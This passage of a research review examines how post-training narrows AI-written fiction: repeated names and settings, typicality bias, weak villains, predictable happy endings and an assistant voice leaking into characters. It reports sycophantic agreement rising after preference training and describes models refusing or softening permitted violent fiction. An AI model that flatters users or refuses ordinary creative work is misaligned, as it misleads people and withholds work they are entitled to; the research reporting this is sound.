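| Khoriaty and colleagues: general requests, Olmo 2 (7B) | 68 | 59 | 58 |
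| Karouzos and colleagues: 15 tasks, Olmo 3 chat (7B) | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Karouzos and colleagues: 15 tasks, Olmo 3 reasoning (7B) | 38 | 34 | 38 |

In every row, the final stage has the smallest effect or ties for the smallest. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. On story prompts, these versions kept almost all of the base model's diversity, and an AI judge rated their stories about as highly as the base model's. Rewards for mathematics, code and following instructions apparently did little to change the model's fiction.

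The full chat and reasoning versions wrote much less varied stories than the base model. The base model's 16 responses to a story prompt were as varied as about 6.9 completely different stories, compared with about 2.6 for the final versions. Yet the AI judge preferred the final versions' stories more than 97% of the time, so a narrower range can come with a large gain in the quality of each story, at least as judged by an AI.

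### From the stage to the cause

SFT reduced Olmo 3's diversity with one set of examples and increased it with another, so the training stage alone doesn't explain much. The reasoning version's SFT used the output of just two AI models, and that version lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The chat version started from this narrowed model and went through another round of SFT on examples from a wider range of sources, which typically restored about 40% of the lost diversity.

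The order of the stages also matters. DPO removed far more diversity from the chat version than from the reasoning version, which had already lost most of it. Someone who studied only the reasoning version would have attributed the loss to SFT and concluded that preference training had little effect. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data influence when and how abruptly diversity disappears. They are less hopeful that better data would raise the final level, since both versions ended with roughly a third of the base model's diversity.

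Li and colleagues say their result locates the change but does not explain it. They suggest several possible causes, including judges who favour conventional stories and SFT examples full of practical, task-oriented prose. Human judges' tastes could have affected Olmo 3 only indirectly, because AI models supplied its preference pairs. The developers, Ettinger and colleagues, also tested the 32-billion-parameter chat model on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's chat responses with another model's. They report that DPO raised its score from 42.2 to 69.7, and that the score fell to 59.8 after reinforcement learning. The stage that muted the stories most therefore also made ordinary answers most appealing to an AI judge. This overlap in timing doesn't show that the two effects are linked, but it fits the idea that a style suited to chat spreads into fiction.

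Researchers could test this by training separately on parts of the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) did so for another side effect, a model's tendency to agree with its user. This tendency more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after DPO. Training only on the 125,000 pairs that contrast a strong model's response with a weak model's produced more agreement than training only on the 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged.

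Nobody has yet reported the same experiment with *New Yorker* openings. If training on the judged pairs flattened stories more, the judge's taste would be the most likely cause. If training on the strong-against-weak pairs flattened them more, the cause would more likely be the strong model's habits, which Olmo 3 would have picked up without anyone choosing them.

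## Does preference training cause the overused words, names and settings?

The most direct attempt to link overused words to human judges' tastes used scientific abstracts rather than fiction. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the chat model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

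The figure for "nuanced" is less reliable than it looks, because the base model's rate of 0.6 per million comes from only one or two uses in about 2.3 million words. "Radar" also rose by about 2,600%, apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar and the chat model kept to the topic. The overall pattern is more reliable. The chat model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors had in the missing halves.

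This comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the chat model had also gone through SFT and safety training. Juzek and Ward reply that nobody has shown those steps to cause overuse, which is a weak reason to rule them out. Their second experiment is more useful because it tests whether raters like the words.

They had the chat model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. From these they chose 30 pairs of nearly equal length, in which one version had many of the words that post-training had made more common and the other had few. They left out versions with the most notorious AI words, such as "delve" and "realm". They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. In 52.4% of choices, participants picked the version with more of the words that post-training had made more common.

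Juzek and Ward excluded almost half the participants, mostly for failing questions that checked whether they were reading, leaving 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. Their main test found the preference statistically significant, but it treats all the ratings as independent even though each person supplied up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between texts, but it tests whether the rate differs from zero rather than from 50%, which is the relevant comparison. Its figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points around 52.4%, so they don't rule out an even split.

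When the richer version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and suspect that the word stood out. Their earlier experiment, in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), was inconclusive but found signs that participants were wary of "delve". People who have learned to recognise AI prose are a poor substitute for raters who judged responses before anyone associated these words with chatbots.

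The earlier study looked for other explanations. The overused words it listed were far less common in Wikipedia, news text and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also weren't especially common in any one variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of Nigerian raters. But the samples for most varieties contained only about a million words, so a difference in rare words could easily have gone undetected.

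### How a slight preference could become a habit

If the preference is real, its small size is no objection, because training can amplify it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two texts is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one to the other:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096

The formula for the optimum multiplies each text's probability by exp(r/β), so the odds of the favoured text against the other grow by a factor of exp(0.096/β). The result depends heavily on β, the price of drifting from the reference model:

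| β | Odds of the favoured text multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 6.8 |
| 0.02 | about 120 |

If the reference model were equally likely to write either text, then with β at 0.02 the trained model would write the less favoured one under 1% of the time, even though nearly half the raters preferred it.

The example assumes that the reward model learned the raters' preference exactly, that training reached the ideal solution and that nothing else affected the rewards of the two texts. It also compares whole abstracts that differ in many words, so the multiplier doesn't apply to any single word. If the true preference is 50%, the multiplier is 1 for any value of β.

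By the same arithmetic, with β at 0.1, a preference rate of 46.6% for "nuanced" would cut the word's odds to about a quarter of their starting value, but it became more than 80 times as common. Either the people who rated responses for Llama had different tastes from Juzek and Ward's participants, or something other than raters' preferences made the word common.

### Elias in the lighthouse

AI-written fiction has its own overused words, including character names, occupations and settings. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four small chat models "Write a story" and four similar prompts, 1,000 times per prompt. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Three are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven are occupations, including "keeper", "clockmaker" and "librarian", and the last is "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the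 stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The models all used the lighthouse, but each had its own pattern of names. The table gives uses per million words, and its last column covers the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data.

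| Word | Novels | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 3 (7B) | Olmo 3's training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 53 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 22 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 10 |

Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's public training data for the source of the overused words. At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The increase suggests that preference training may contribute, but the words' frequency in the data can't by itself explain how often the model uses them. Nearly nine in ten of the generated stories contained at least one of the words, a far higher share than in any of the training sets. "Lighthouse" appeared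 about 190 times as often in the generated stories as in the post-training stories, and "Elara" about 60 times as often.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training steers models towards the safest examples. Many of the training stories are fan fiction about copyrighted characters, and some contain adult content. A model that learned to avoid both might write about lonely lighthouse keepers and kindly clockmakers instead. That would fit the quaintness of the stories, but it is a conjecture that the researchers leave for future work. It also doesn't explain why the models write about lighthouses rather than schools or bakeries, which are just as harmless.

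Different kinds of request may explain part of the gap. Most of the training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and someone who asks for a story about a video-game hero is unlikely to get a character named Elias. A fairer comparison would use only training stories written for bare requests such as "write a story", where the 11 words may be much more common. However, Hamilton and Mimno say that more complex prompts produced similar behaviour, which limits how much the kind of request could explain.

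For DPO, they also searched only the preferred response in each pair and left out the rejected one. DPO can make lighthouses more common if they appear more often in preferred stories than in rejected ones, for example in 8% versus 2%. If they are equally common in both, DPO does not directly train the model to add more.

### What happens when a writer bans the names

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. In most of them, the model had to work five given items into the plot. Elara accounted for 18% of the named characters in the English stories, whereas Jacob, the most common name in the American register used for comparison, accounted for 0.7% of people. The repeated names varied by model and language. Google's Gemma named 67 characters Tiber in English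 and none in Spanish or French, but Elias was common in Gemini's stories in all four languages.

A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help, and neither did letting a model reason before it wrote. Banning each model's 20 most common names worked better, reducing the chance that two characters shared a name from about 7% to 2%. But the models began repeating new names instead. Gemma switched to Hemlock, and Llama 3.3, which had seldom named its characters, called 78 of them Zorvath. The names also became less realistic. The share of characters in English stories whose names appeared in the American register fell from 52% to 20%. Hobbyists who keep lists of banned phrases will probably see similar substitutions.

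Mozo Quesada and colleagues didn't compare stages of training, so their study can't identify the cause, but it suggests that the problem isn't specific to the name Elara. When a ban removes that name, another takes its place, so the models seem to put too much probability on whichever name ranks first.

### A preference for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this concentration. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so Zhang and colleagues argue that raters favour typical text even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and tested for it on 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to judge a response more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability than the other response in the pair.

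They add this bias to the reward, with α as its strength:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the text, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several stories are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises each story's original probability to the power γ and rescales. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose a model has three equally good openings and uses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With γ at 2, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. With γ at 5, the model uses the most common opening 97% of the time.

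Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measures typicality. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. The ratings were also for helpfulness rather than enjoyment of a story. The study is therefore good evidence that the bias exists but gives little indication of how strongly it narrows fiction.

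Typicality bias also doesn't easily explain why models overuse the name Elara. A preference for typical human writing should favour names that are common in human writing, and Elara hardly ever appears in novels. The theory can still work if SFT has already made Elara a leading candidate, because preference training would then make models choose it even more often. In that case, preference training would explain why one name dominates, but not why that name is Elara.

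### Asking for several stories at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, called verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five responses and a probability for each. When a model was asked in the ordinary way to begin a story with "Without a goodbye", it repeatedly wrote that Elara had vanished and that "her side of the bed was cold". With the new prompt, it wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

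Thirty people per task rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Five at a time | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all the improvement for jokes came from asking for five at a time, while only the version with probabilities made a noticeable difference for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers, or worse, but its tests included simple questions with many correct answers, which are very different from fiction.

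Mozo Quesada and colleagues adapted the method to names. They had each model write a story with placeholders for the characters, then suggest five sets of names with probabilities. The chance that two characters shared a name fell by 89%, from 7.3% to 0.8%. Placeholders without the five suggestions reduced it only to about 3%. Rejecting repeated names as well brought the total reduction to 95%. Three readers compared some of these stories with ordinary ones and showed no significant preference, so more varied names don't necessarily make a story better.

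The success of these prompts supports the view that post-training makes alternatives unlikely without erasing them. It isn't evidence for typicality bias in particular, because the prompts could work whatever had narrowed the model's choices.

### Are the words already there before preference training?

The strongest evidence against blaming preference training comes from *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree." Oak made up 95% of the answers to that request, compared with 31% of first answers in a study of American students. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

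Parikh then gave the same requests to a version of Olmo 3 from each stage of its training. The table shows how often each version's answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models, and how often it picked "serendipity" when free to choose any word.

| Stage | Matched the most common answer (%) | Picked "serendipity" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 23 | 0 |
| SFT | 54 | 14 |
| DPO | 58 | 7 |
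| Reinforcement learning | 57 | 2 |

Most of the shift towards the shared answers happened during SFT. DPO added little, and it made "serendipity" less common. Some of the shift during SFT reflects the model learning to answer requests, so Parikh checked how base models ranked about six popular answers in each category. The base models ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT didn't raise that share.

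Pretraining therefore seems to supply many of the shared answers, though word frequency alone doesn't determine them. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet carrot made up 92% of the vegetable answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), by Fortier, Chen and West, similarly concludes that SFT reveals and amplifies sameness already present in the base model. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026), by Samanta, Holtzman and West, found that in tasks such as picking random numbers, a leading answer in one family's base model predicted the answer that a different family settled on during post-training. Preference training then consolidated that choice.

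One-word answers may understate what preference training does to longer text. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how far the responses of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open model family, differed in meaning. The distance fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Preference training made the two separately trained models more alike. A story involves hundreds of choices, so effects too small to change a one-word answer could still add up to similar plots.

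When Zhang and colleagues had versions of Tülu 3 continue poems, diversity on their scale fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30% after each stage.

### Copied data and sampling

Olmo 3 could also have learned the name Elara before preference training, if it was common in the SFT examples that, according to Karouzos and colleagues, came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Olmo 3 mostly wrote Elara and GPT-5.4-Mini mostly wrote Mara, but the older GPT models may have used different names from GPT-5.4-Mini.

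Parikh found a small trace of such copying. "Serendipity" appears in only 395 of Olmo 3's 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of them, a model had invented the output of a random-word tool, and "serendipity" was the most common result. This is only a correlation. Parikh proposes testing it directly by training an open base model with and without the examples that contain the word. SFT does not necessarily narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can raise or lower diversity towards that of the training examples, depending on the model and the data.

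Evidence from Chinese also suggests that ordinary SFT and DPO don't automatically create verbal habits. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin version of the "not X but Y" construction. Commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Of 12 small open models at the base, SFT or DPO stage, ten used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. The commercial models probably differ from the small ones in size, data and later training, and the comparison can't show which of these matters.

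Sampling can exaggerate any of these effects. At a low temperature, a model that slightly favours the name Elara will write it nearly every time. But temperature doesn't explain all of the repetition. Zhang and colleagues generated poems at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, and at comparable quality their prompt still produced more variety than the ordinary one.

Two DeepSeek models show how much a model's answers can depend on training after the base model. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same pretrained model, but V3.2 went through further training and a new reinforcement-learning recipe. At the same requested temperature, V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, compared with seven categories for V3.2. Parikh also scored how far each model's answers departed from the other models' answers, and V3.2 came third out of 105. When Parikh set the temperature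 to zero, about two thirds of the gap between the two models disappeared. The later training therefore mostly spread out the model's choices, but it also changed some of its most likely answers.

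## Are villains, violence and unhappy endings softened?

Critics who say that AI fiction avoids darkness may mean any of four things. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which Pryce, a moneylender, breaks a baker's fingers over an unpaid debt. The model may refuse and offer a nonviolent scene instead. It may tone down the harm, so that Pryce closes the bakery door and the baker next appears with a bandaged hand. It may give Pryce a conscience, so that he breaks one finger and then starts to cry about his own father's debts. Or it may write the violence as requested but end the story happily, with the village paying off the loan.

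A developer's content rules could produce the refusal and the bandage. The tears and the rescue more probably come from tendencies the model learned in training, and a writer who asks for a bleaker version may get one. Softening isn't always a fault. Many good writers keep violence off the page, so the bandage is a problem only if the novelist wanted readers to see the hand.

### How well chat models play villains

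The main evidence about villains comes from *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), in which chat models played characters from books such as *Les Misérables* and *East of Eden*. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had sorted the characters into four moral levels, and the researchers chose 200 from each. The levels are moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean; flawed but good characters; egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm; and villains, such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon.

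Each model received a character's profile, a scene and an instruction to play the part as an expert actor. An AI judge then listed every inconsistency with the character's traits and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores and how common each level was in the full collection of about 54,600 portrayals.

| Moral level | Average score | Share of the collection (%) |
|---|---|---|
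| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 23.6 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 46.3 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 27.5 |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.6 |

The largest drop in score, 0.43, comes with the egoists, and villains score only 0.09 lower than egoists. If the models struggled mainly with violence or cruelty, villains should have scored much lower than egoists. The difficulty seems to begin with selfishness, which suggests it is more a side effect of training models to be helpful and honest than the result of a filter on harmful content.

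Yi and colleagues illustrate a common failure with a scene from a fantasy novel in which Maeve, a manipulative queen, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the original, she tries to seduce him by taking the shapes of other women, and he turns her down. When Claude Opus 4.1 played the scene, Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he threatened to send her back "in pieces". In the version by GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the two probe each other with veiled provocations. Claude's villains are less cunning than the originals but no kinder, so this failure differs from all four kinds of softening.

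Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than it discourages aggression. The judge's notes on the scene suggest another possible explanation, which is that a manipulator has to hold something back over several exchanges, and this is hard to write whatever a model's training has discouraged. Claude's version lost 16 points, nine for giving away information (Maeve offers the location of a key, and Erawan talks about his brother) and seven for snarling and shoving.

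### How large is the gap?

The judge's severity ratings go into a formula:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

D is the total of the severity points, D_m is the largest single deduction, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates characters with more lines, who have more chances to make mistakes.

Claude's Maeve lost 5 points for the key and 3 for her rage, so D is 8 and D_m is 5. Yi and colleagues don't give the number of turns, but if she spoke six times, her score would be

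5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4

GLM's Maeve had one 4-point lapse, a reckless provocation. With the same six turns, she would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5.

The average villain scored 0.59 lower than the average paragon. One extra point of severity lowers a score by 0.5, or by 0.6 if it also makes the character's worst lapse one point worse. The gap is therefore equivalent to little more than one point of severity, such as a judge rating one lapse 4 instead of 3. Speaking four fewer times would also lower a character's score by 0.6, without any extra mistakes. Yi and colleagues don't report how often characters at each level spoke, so part of the gap could come from villains having fewer lines.

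The gap is small but consistent. It hardly changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or let the models reason before answering, and they report that every model did worse with antagonists. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a systematic bias in the judge could also produce a consistent gap.

### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training, but they tested only chat models. Without base models for comparison, their study can't show whether post-training created the gap or the models already had it. They also relied on a language model as the judge and report no check of its ratings against human readers. The judge might, for instance, penalise a cruel character for being charming, even when the character uses charm to get close to people.

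Another explanation is that villains are rare. They make up only 2.6% of the collection, and if they are also rare in pretraining data, models have had less to learn from. Rarity can't explain the largest drop, however, because egoists are more common in the collection than paragons and still score half a point lower.

The results for individual traits give the safety explanation only partial support. Negative traits such as cruelty had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, some of the highest penalties were for hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, which are the opposite of what assistant training rewards. But safety training gives a model no reason to avoid loyalty, and loyal paragons had a higher average penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33), while loyal villains had a higher one still (3.74). Some vicious characters also had low penalties,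 such as Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully in *Trainspotting* (1.29).

Yi and colleagues also argue that the models with the most safety training were the worst affected, citing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came 10th and 16th of 18 entries for playing villains. But they didn't measure how much safety training any model had, and DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took the two lowest places. Lambert expected Grok models to write better because they are "wackier", but Grok 4 came 13th. Kimi K2, whose developers he believes took care over creative writing, came third. The rankings fit differences in how much attention developers gave to fiction at least as well as they fit differences in safety training.

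A better test would give the same scenes to a base model and to chat versions of it trained with and without safety data. The scenes should come from unpublished fiction, because a base model trained on *East of Eden* may reproduce the villain's lines from the book. Every character should also have the same number of lines. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Hobbyists' models with the safety training removed are only a rough substitute, since the removal can change other things too.

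### Do the stories end too happily?

Evidence that chat models tend to write happy endings goes back to GPT-4. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) sorted human and GPT-4 stories by how the characters' fortunes rise and fall. Two of the shapes end badly: a gradual fall, and a fall followed by a rise and another fall. They made up 23.9% of the human stories and 3.0% of GPT-4's. In more than half of GPT-4's stories, a character gets into trouble and out again, which was also the most common shape among the human stories.

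Tian and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning from human feedback as one possible cause. Stories of steady success made up only 4.4% of the human stories but 13.0% of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had merely exaggerated common patterns, this rare shape would have become rarer, so something seems to have favoured success itself. It could have been the taste of the people who rated GPT-4's responses, but ruling out pretraining would require stories from the base model.

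Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, studied what a model writes when the user specifies almost nothing. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, asking, for instance, for a "potential" American story. Most of the 11,800 stories had the same plot. In the typical American version, a woman comes home from a stressful job in the city and learns that her small town is in trouble, perhaps because a developer wants to demolish its old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives and she stays. In one Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their smartphones rediscover their heritage at a festival of traditional dance.

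The conflicts in these stories are minor from the start, and romance is almost absent. The model seldom invents a villain, so there is rarely one to soften. Rettberg and Wigers attribute this to language models amplifying common patterns, and suspect the influence of self-published novels and scripts for the Hallmark channel's feel-good films. If they are right, the tendency comes from pretraining, but they had no base model to check this with. Their prompt may also have encouraged wholesomeness. It asks for a "potential Norwegian story" without supplying a plot, which sounds like a request to represent Norway, and a village festival is a more obvious way to do that than a murder. The study is good evidence of the model's default, but it doesn't test whether the model could write something harsher on request.

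*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found a similar shortage of enemies in AI-written science fiction. It mapped the relationships between characters and marked them as positive or negative. In the AI-written stories, friendly characters formed close-knit groups, and hostile ties were sparser than in the human-written stories.

### Endings that readers can see coming

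Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how early a story gives away its ending. In *Spoiler Alert*, they stopped each story after every sentence from the 10% point onwards and had an AI model, Qwen3-32B, write 100 possible endings. A smaller Qwen model then judged whether each one matched the actual ending. If 85 of the 100 were wrong, the story was still hard to predict at that point.

In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village," for example, a married man walks a woman home through the snow, and she invites him up to see her tiny apartment. At 91% of the way through the story, 45 of the 100 guesses were still wrong, and in some of those he pulled her into his arms.

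The table shows the average percentage of wrong guesses for human stories and for chat models' stories. The plan in the last row is a detailed outline, given to the model, of what each scene should reveal or withhold.

| Stories | Whole story | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 76.5 | 60.7 |
| Tell Me A Story (workshop writers) | 69.3 | 31.1 |
| StoryStar (amateur website) | 65.6 | 37.5 |
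| Ten leading chat models | 63.0 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.6 | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a plan | 74.9 | 34.0 |

By the last fifth of a chat model's story, nearly four in five guesses were right. Sui and colleagues also found that when a chat model's story became less predictable, the uncertainty soon fell. At its lowest point in the next ten steps, only 23% of it remained, compared with 52% in *The New Yorker*. Claude's Maeve, who gives away the key's location when she should be bargaining with it, would be a small example of this.

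The comparison with human authors is weaker because the guesses came from a chat model, Qwen, which may predict other chat models' endings well partly because it would have written the same ones. Sui and colleagues compared their measure with the judgments of five expert readers, but on only six stories, all AI-written. The readers' ratings of tension tended to rise with the measure (a rank correlation of 0.66), but with six stories a correlation of that size could easily be chance. Predictable endings also aren't necessarily happy, since readers can see a tragedy coming too.

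Comparing the same Claude model with and without the plan shows the plan's effect without relying on a comparison between human and AI writing. With the plan, the model kept its endings uncertain for longer and closed about 43% of the gap to *The New Yorker* in the last fifth of the story. Much of the early resolution is therefore a default that a writer can override with detailed instructions, although more than half of the gap remained.

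Short stories by a newer model are predictable too. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) reports that stories of about 250 words by Qwen3.5-27B averaged 4.49 out of 5 for relevance but only 2.13 for surprise, where a 2 means the ending was "easily predictable after a few sentences". Supervised fine-tuning raised surprise to 2.40, but coherence fell from 3.90 to 3.34. A story can become less predictable by making less sense, so a higher surprise score isn't necessarily an improvement.

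None of this work on endings compares a base model with its chat version. Li and colleagues made that comparison and measured a fall in conflict, but they didn't classify how the stories ended. Base models can write happy endings too, as GPT-3 did for Vauhini Vara. The evidence that chat models default to happy, early resolutions is fairly strong, but support for post-training as the cause is mostly circumstantial.

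### What OpenAI's rules allow

A developer's published rules help to separate deliberate limits from habits. OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The version of October 2025 has several rules that bear on fiction:

| Material | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Never, in fiction or otherwise |
| Erotica, illegal or non-consensual sex, extreme gore | Only where the context makes it appropriate, such as artistic or historical work |
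| Detailed instructions for weapons, drugs or other serious harm | No exception for context |
| Praise for violent extremism | Never, though factual or critical treatment is fine |
| Hateful content about protected groups | Depictions allowed in critical, analytical or educational contexts |
| Sensitive text that the user supplies | The model may edit or translate it without adding more |

The rule on erotica and gore is hard to apply to fiction. It makes an exception for artistic contexts, but the document's example is a request for a "steamy story" about two people having sex on a train. In the approved response, the assistant declines to be explicit and writes a milder version, so the softening here is a matter of policy. Asking for a story is evidently not enough to make the context artistic, and the example doesn't show what would be. The rule shouldn't affect Pryce and the baker, because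 a few broken fingers aren't extreme gore.

None of these rules requires characters to show remorse or be rescued. Under the Model Spec, a model should comply with requests for role-play or creative help without imposing an objective point of view. The Spec also allows untrue statements in fiction, so deceitful characters are allowed. A separate guideline on creativity encourages some risk-taking and discourages always choosing the safest or most predictable option. A model that repeatedly ends stories with the heroine returning home to organise a festival does not follow that guideline.

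One default could still tilt stories towards kindness. When a request is ambiguous, the model should assume that the user has a weak preference for kindness, self-actualization, truth and human flourishing. Any instruction overrides this assumption, but "write a story about a moneylender" doesn't specify an ending, so a model trained on this default might end the story with forgiveness. This is speculation, and testing it would require training one model with the default and one without.

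The rules are also an imperfect guide to what the models do. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour. OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* cover topics such as conversations with teenagers and false premises, but do not mention fiction, erotica or gore. Other developers set their own rules, and only two of the 18 entries in Yi and colleagues' ranking of villains were OpenAI models.

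### Why developers set limits

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says it aims to let people create "without arbitrary restrictions" while reducing the risk of real harm. It makes an exception for text that the user supplies. A model may correct the grammar of such a passage because someone who already has it gains little ability to do harm from the edit.

A recipe for methamphetamine is as dangerous in a story as in a manual. If models provided it in fiction, anyone who wanted it could ask for a story about a chemist. Refusing to provide it restricts novelists very little, because a scene in a drug laboratory can be frightening without the correct temperatures.

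That argument doesn't apply to gore or to sex between adults, since a vivid description of a wound doesn't teach anyone how to cause one. The concern there is more about who is reading and whether they want to see it. OpenAI said that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings while still banning sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. A developer could lift an age-based limit for adults without changing what the model tells anyone about making drugs or weapons.

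## Does the assistant's voice leak into narrators and characters?

A character may talk like a chatbot even in a scene that no content rule affects. Post-training teaches a model to explain things clearly, acknowledge the user's feelings, balance different views and sum up at the end. The claim is that these habits spread to narrators and characters who have no reason to share them.

Suppose a woman tells her father, a farmer who rarely talks about feelings, that she is leaving her husband. He might reply, "You'll want the truck, then." If the assistant's voice leaked into his dialogue, he might instead say, "That can't have been an easy decision, and your feelings are valid. I'm sure he's hurting too. What matters is that you're being true to yourself."

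The longer reply consoles her, says something in the husband's defense and ends with a lesson. A father in another story could well talk like that, so a single speech doesn't show that the assistant's voice has leaked into the character. Better evidence would be characters with very different personalities all talking this way, and doing so more often after post-training than before.

### One character among many

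In the usual explanation, a base model learns to imitate many kinds of people because it has to predict text about them. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, it must predict what each of them would do and say. Post-training then consists almost entirely of conversations in which the model writes only the assistant's part. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this training refines a single character, or persona, and makes it the one that users normally meet. The paper credits the idea to many earlier writers.

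This account doesn't by itself predict a leak, since an author with a strong personality can still write other people. Marks and colleagues report that, outside the chat format, a chat model's text mostly resembles a base model's. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the chat template, it completed the text as if the request were part of a computer file.

They also found an exception. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message to complete, in which a user offers it two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means a probability problem about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the result that led to the task Claude normally prefers, whereas its base model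 usually gave each result about a 50% chance.

The missing word belonged to the user, so the assistant's preferences had affected what another speaker said. The comparison with the base model makes post-training the likely cause. But the test involved a choice between tasks in a chat, and a preference for harmless tasks doesn't show that the assistant's voice leaks into fictional characters, for example by making a farmer talk like a therapist.

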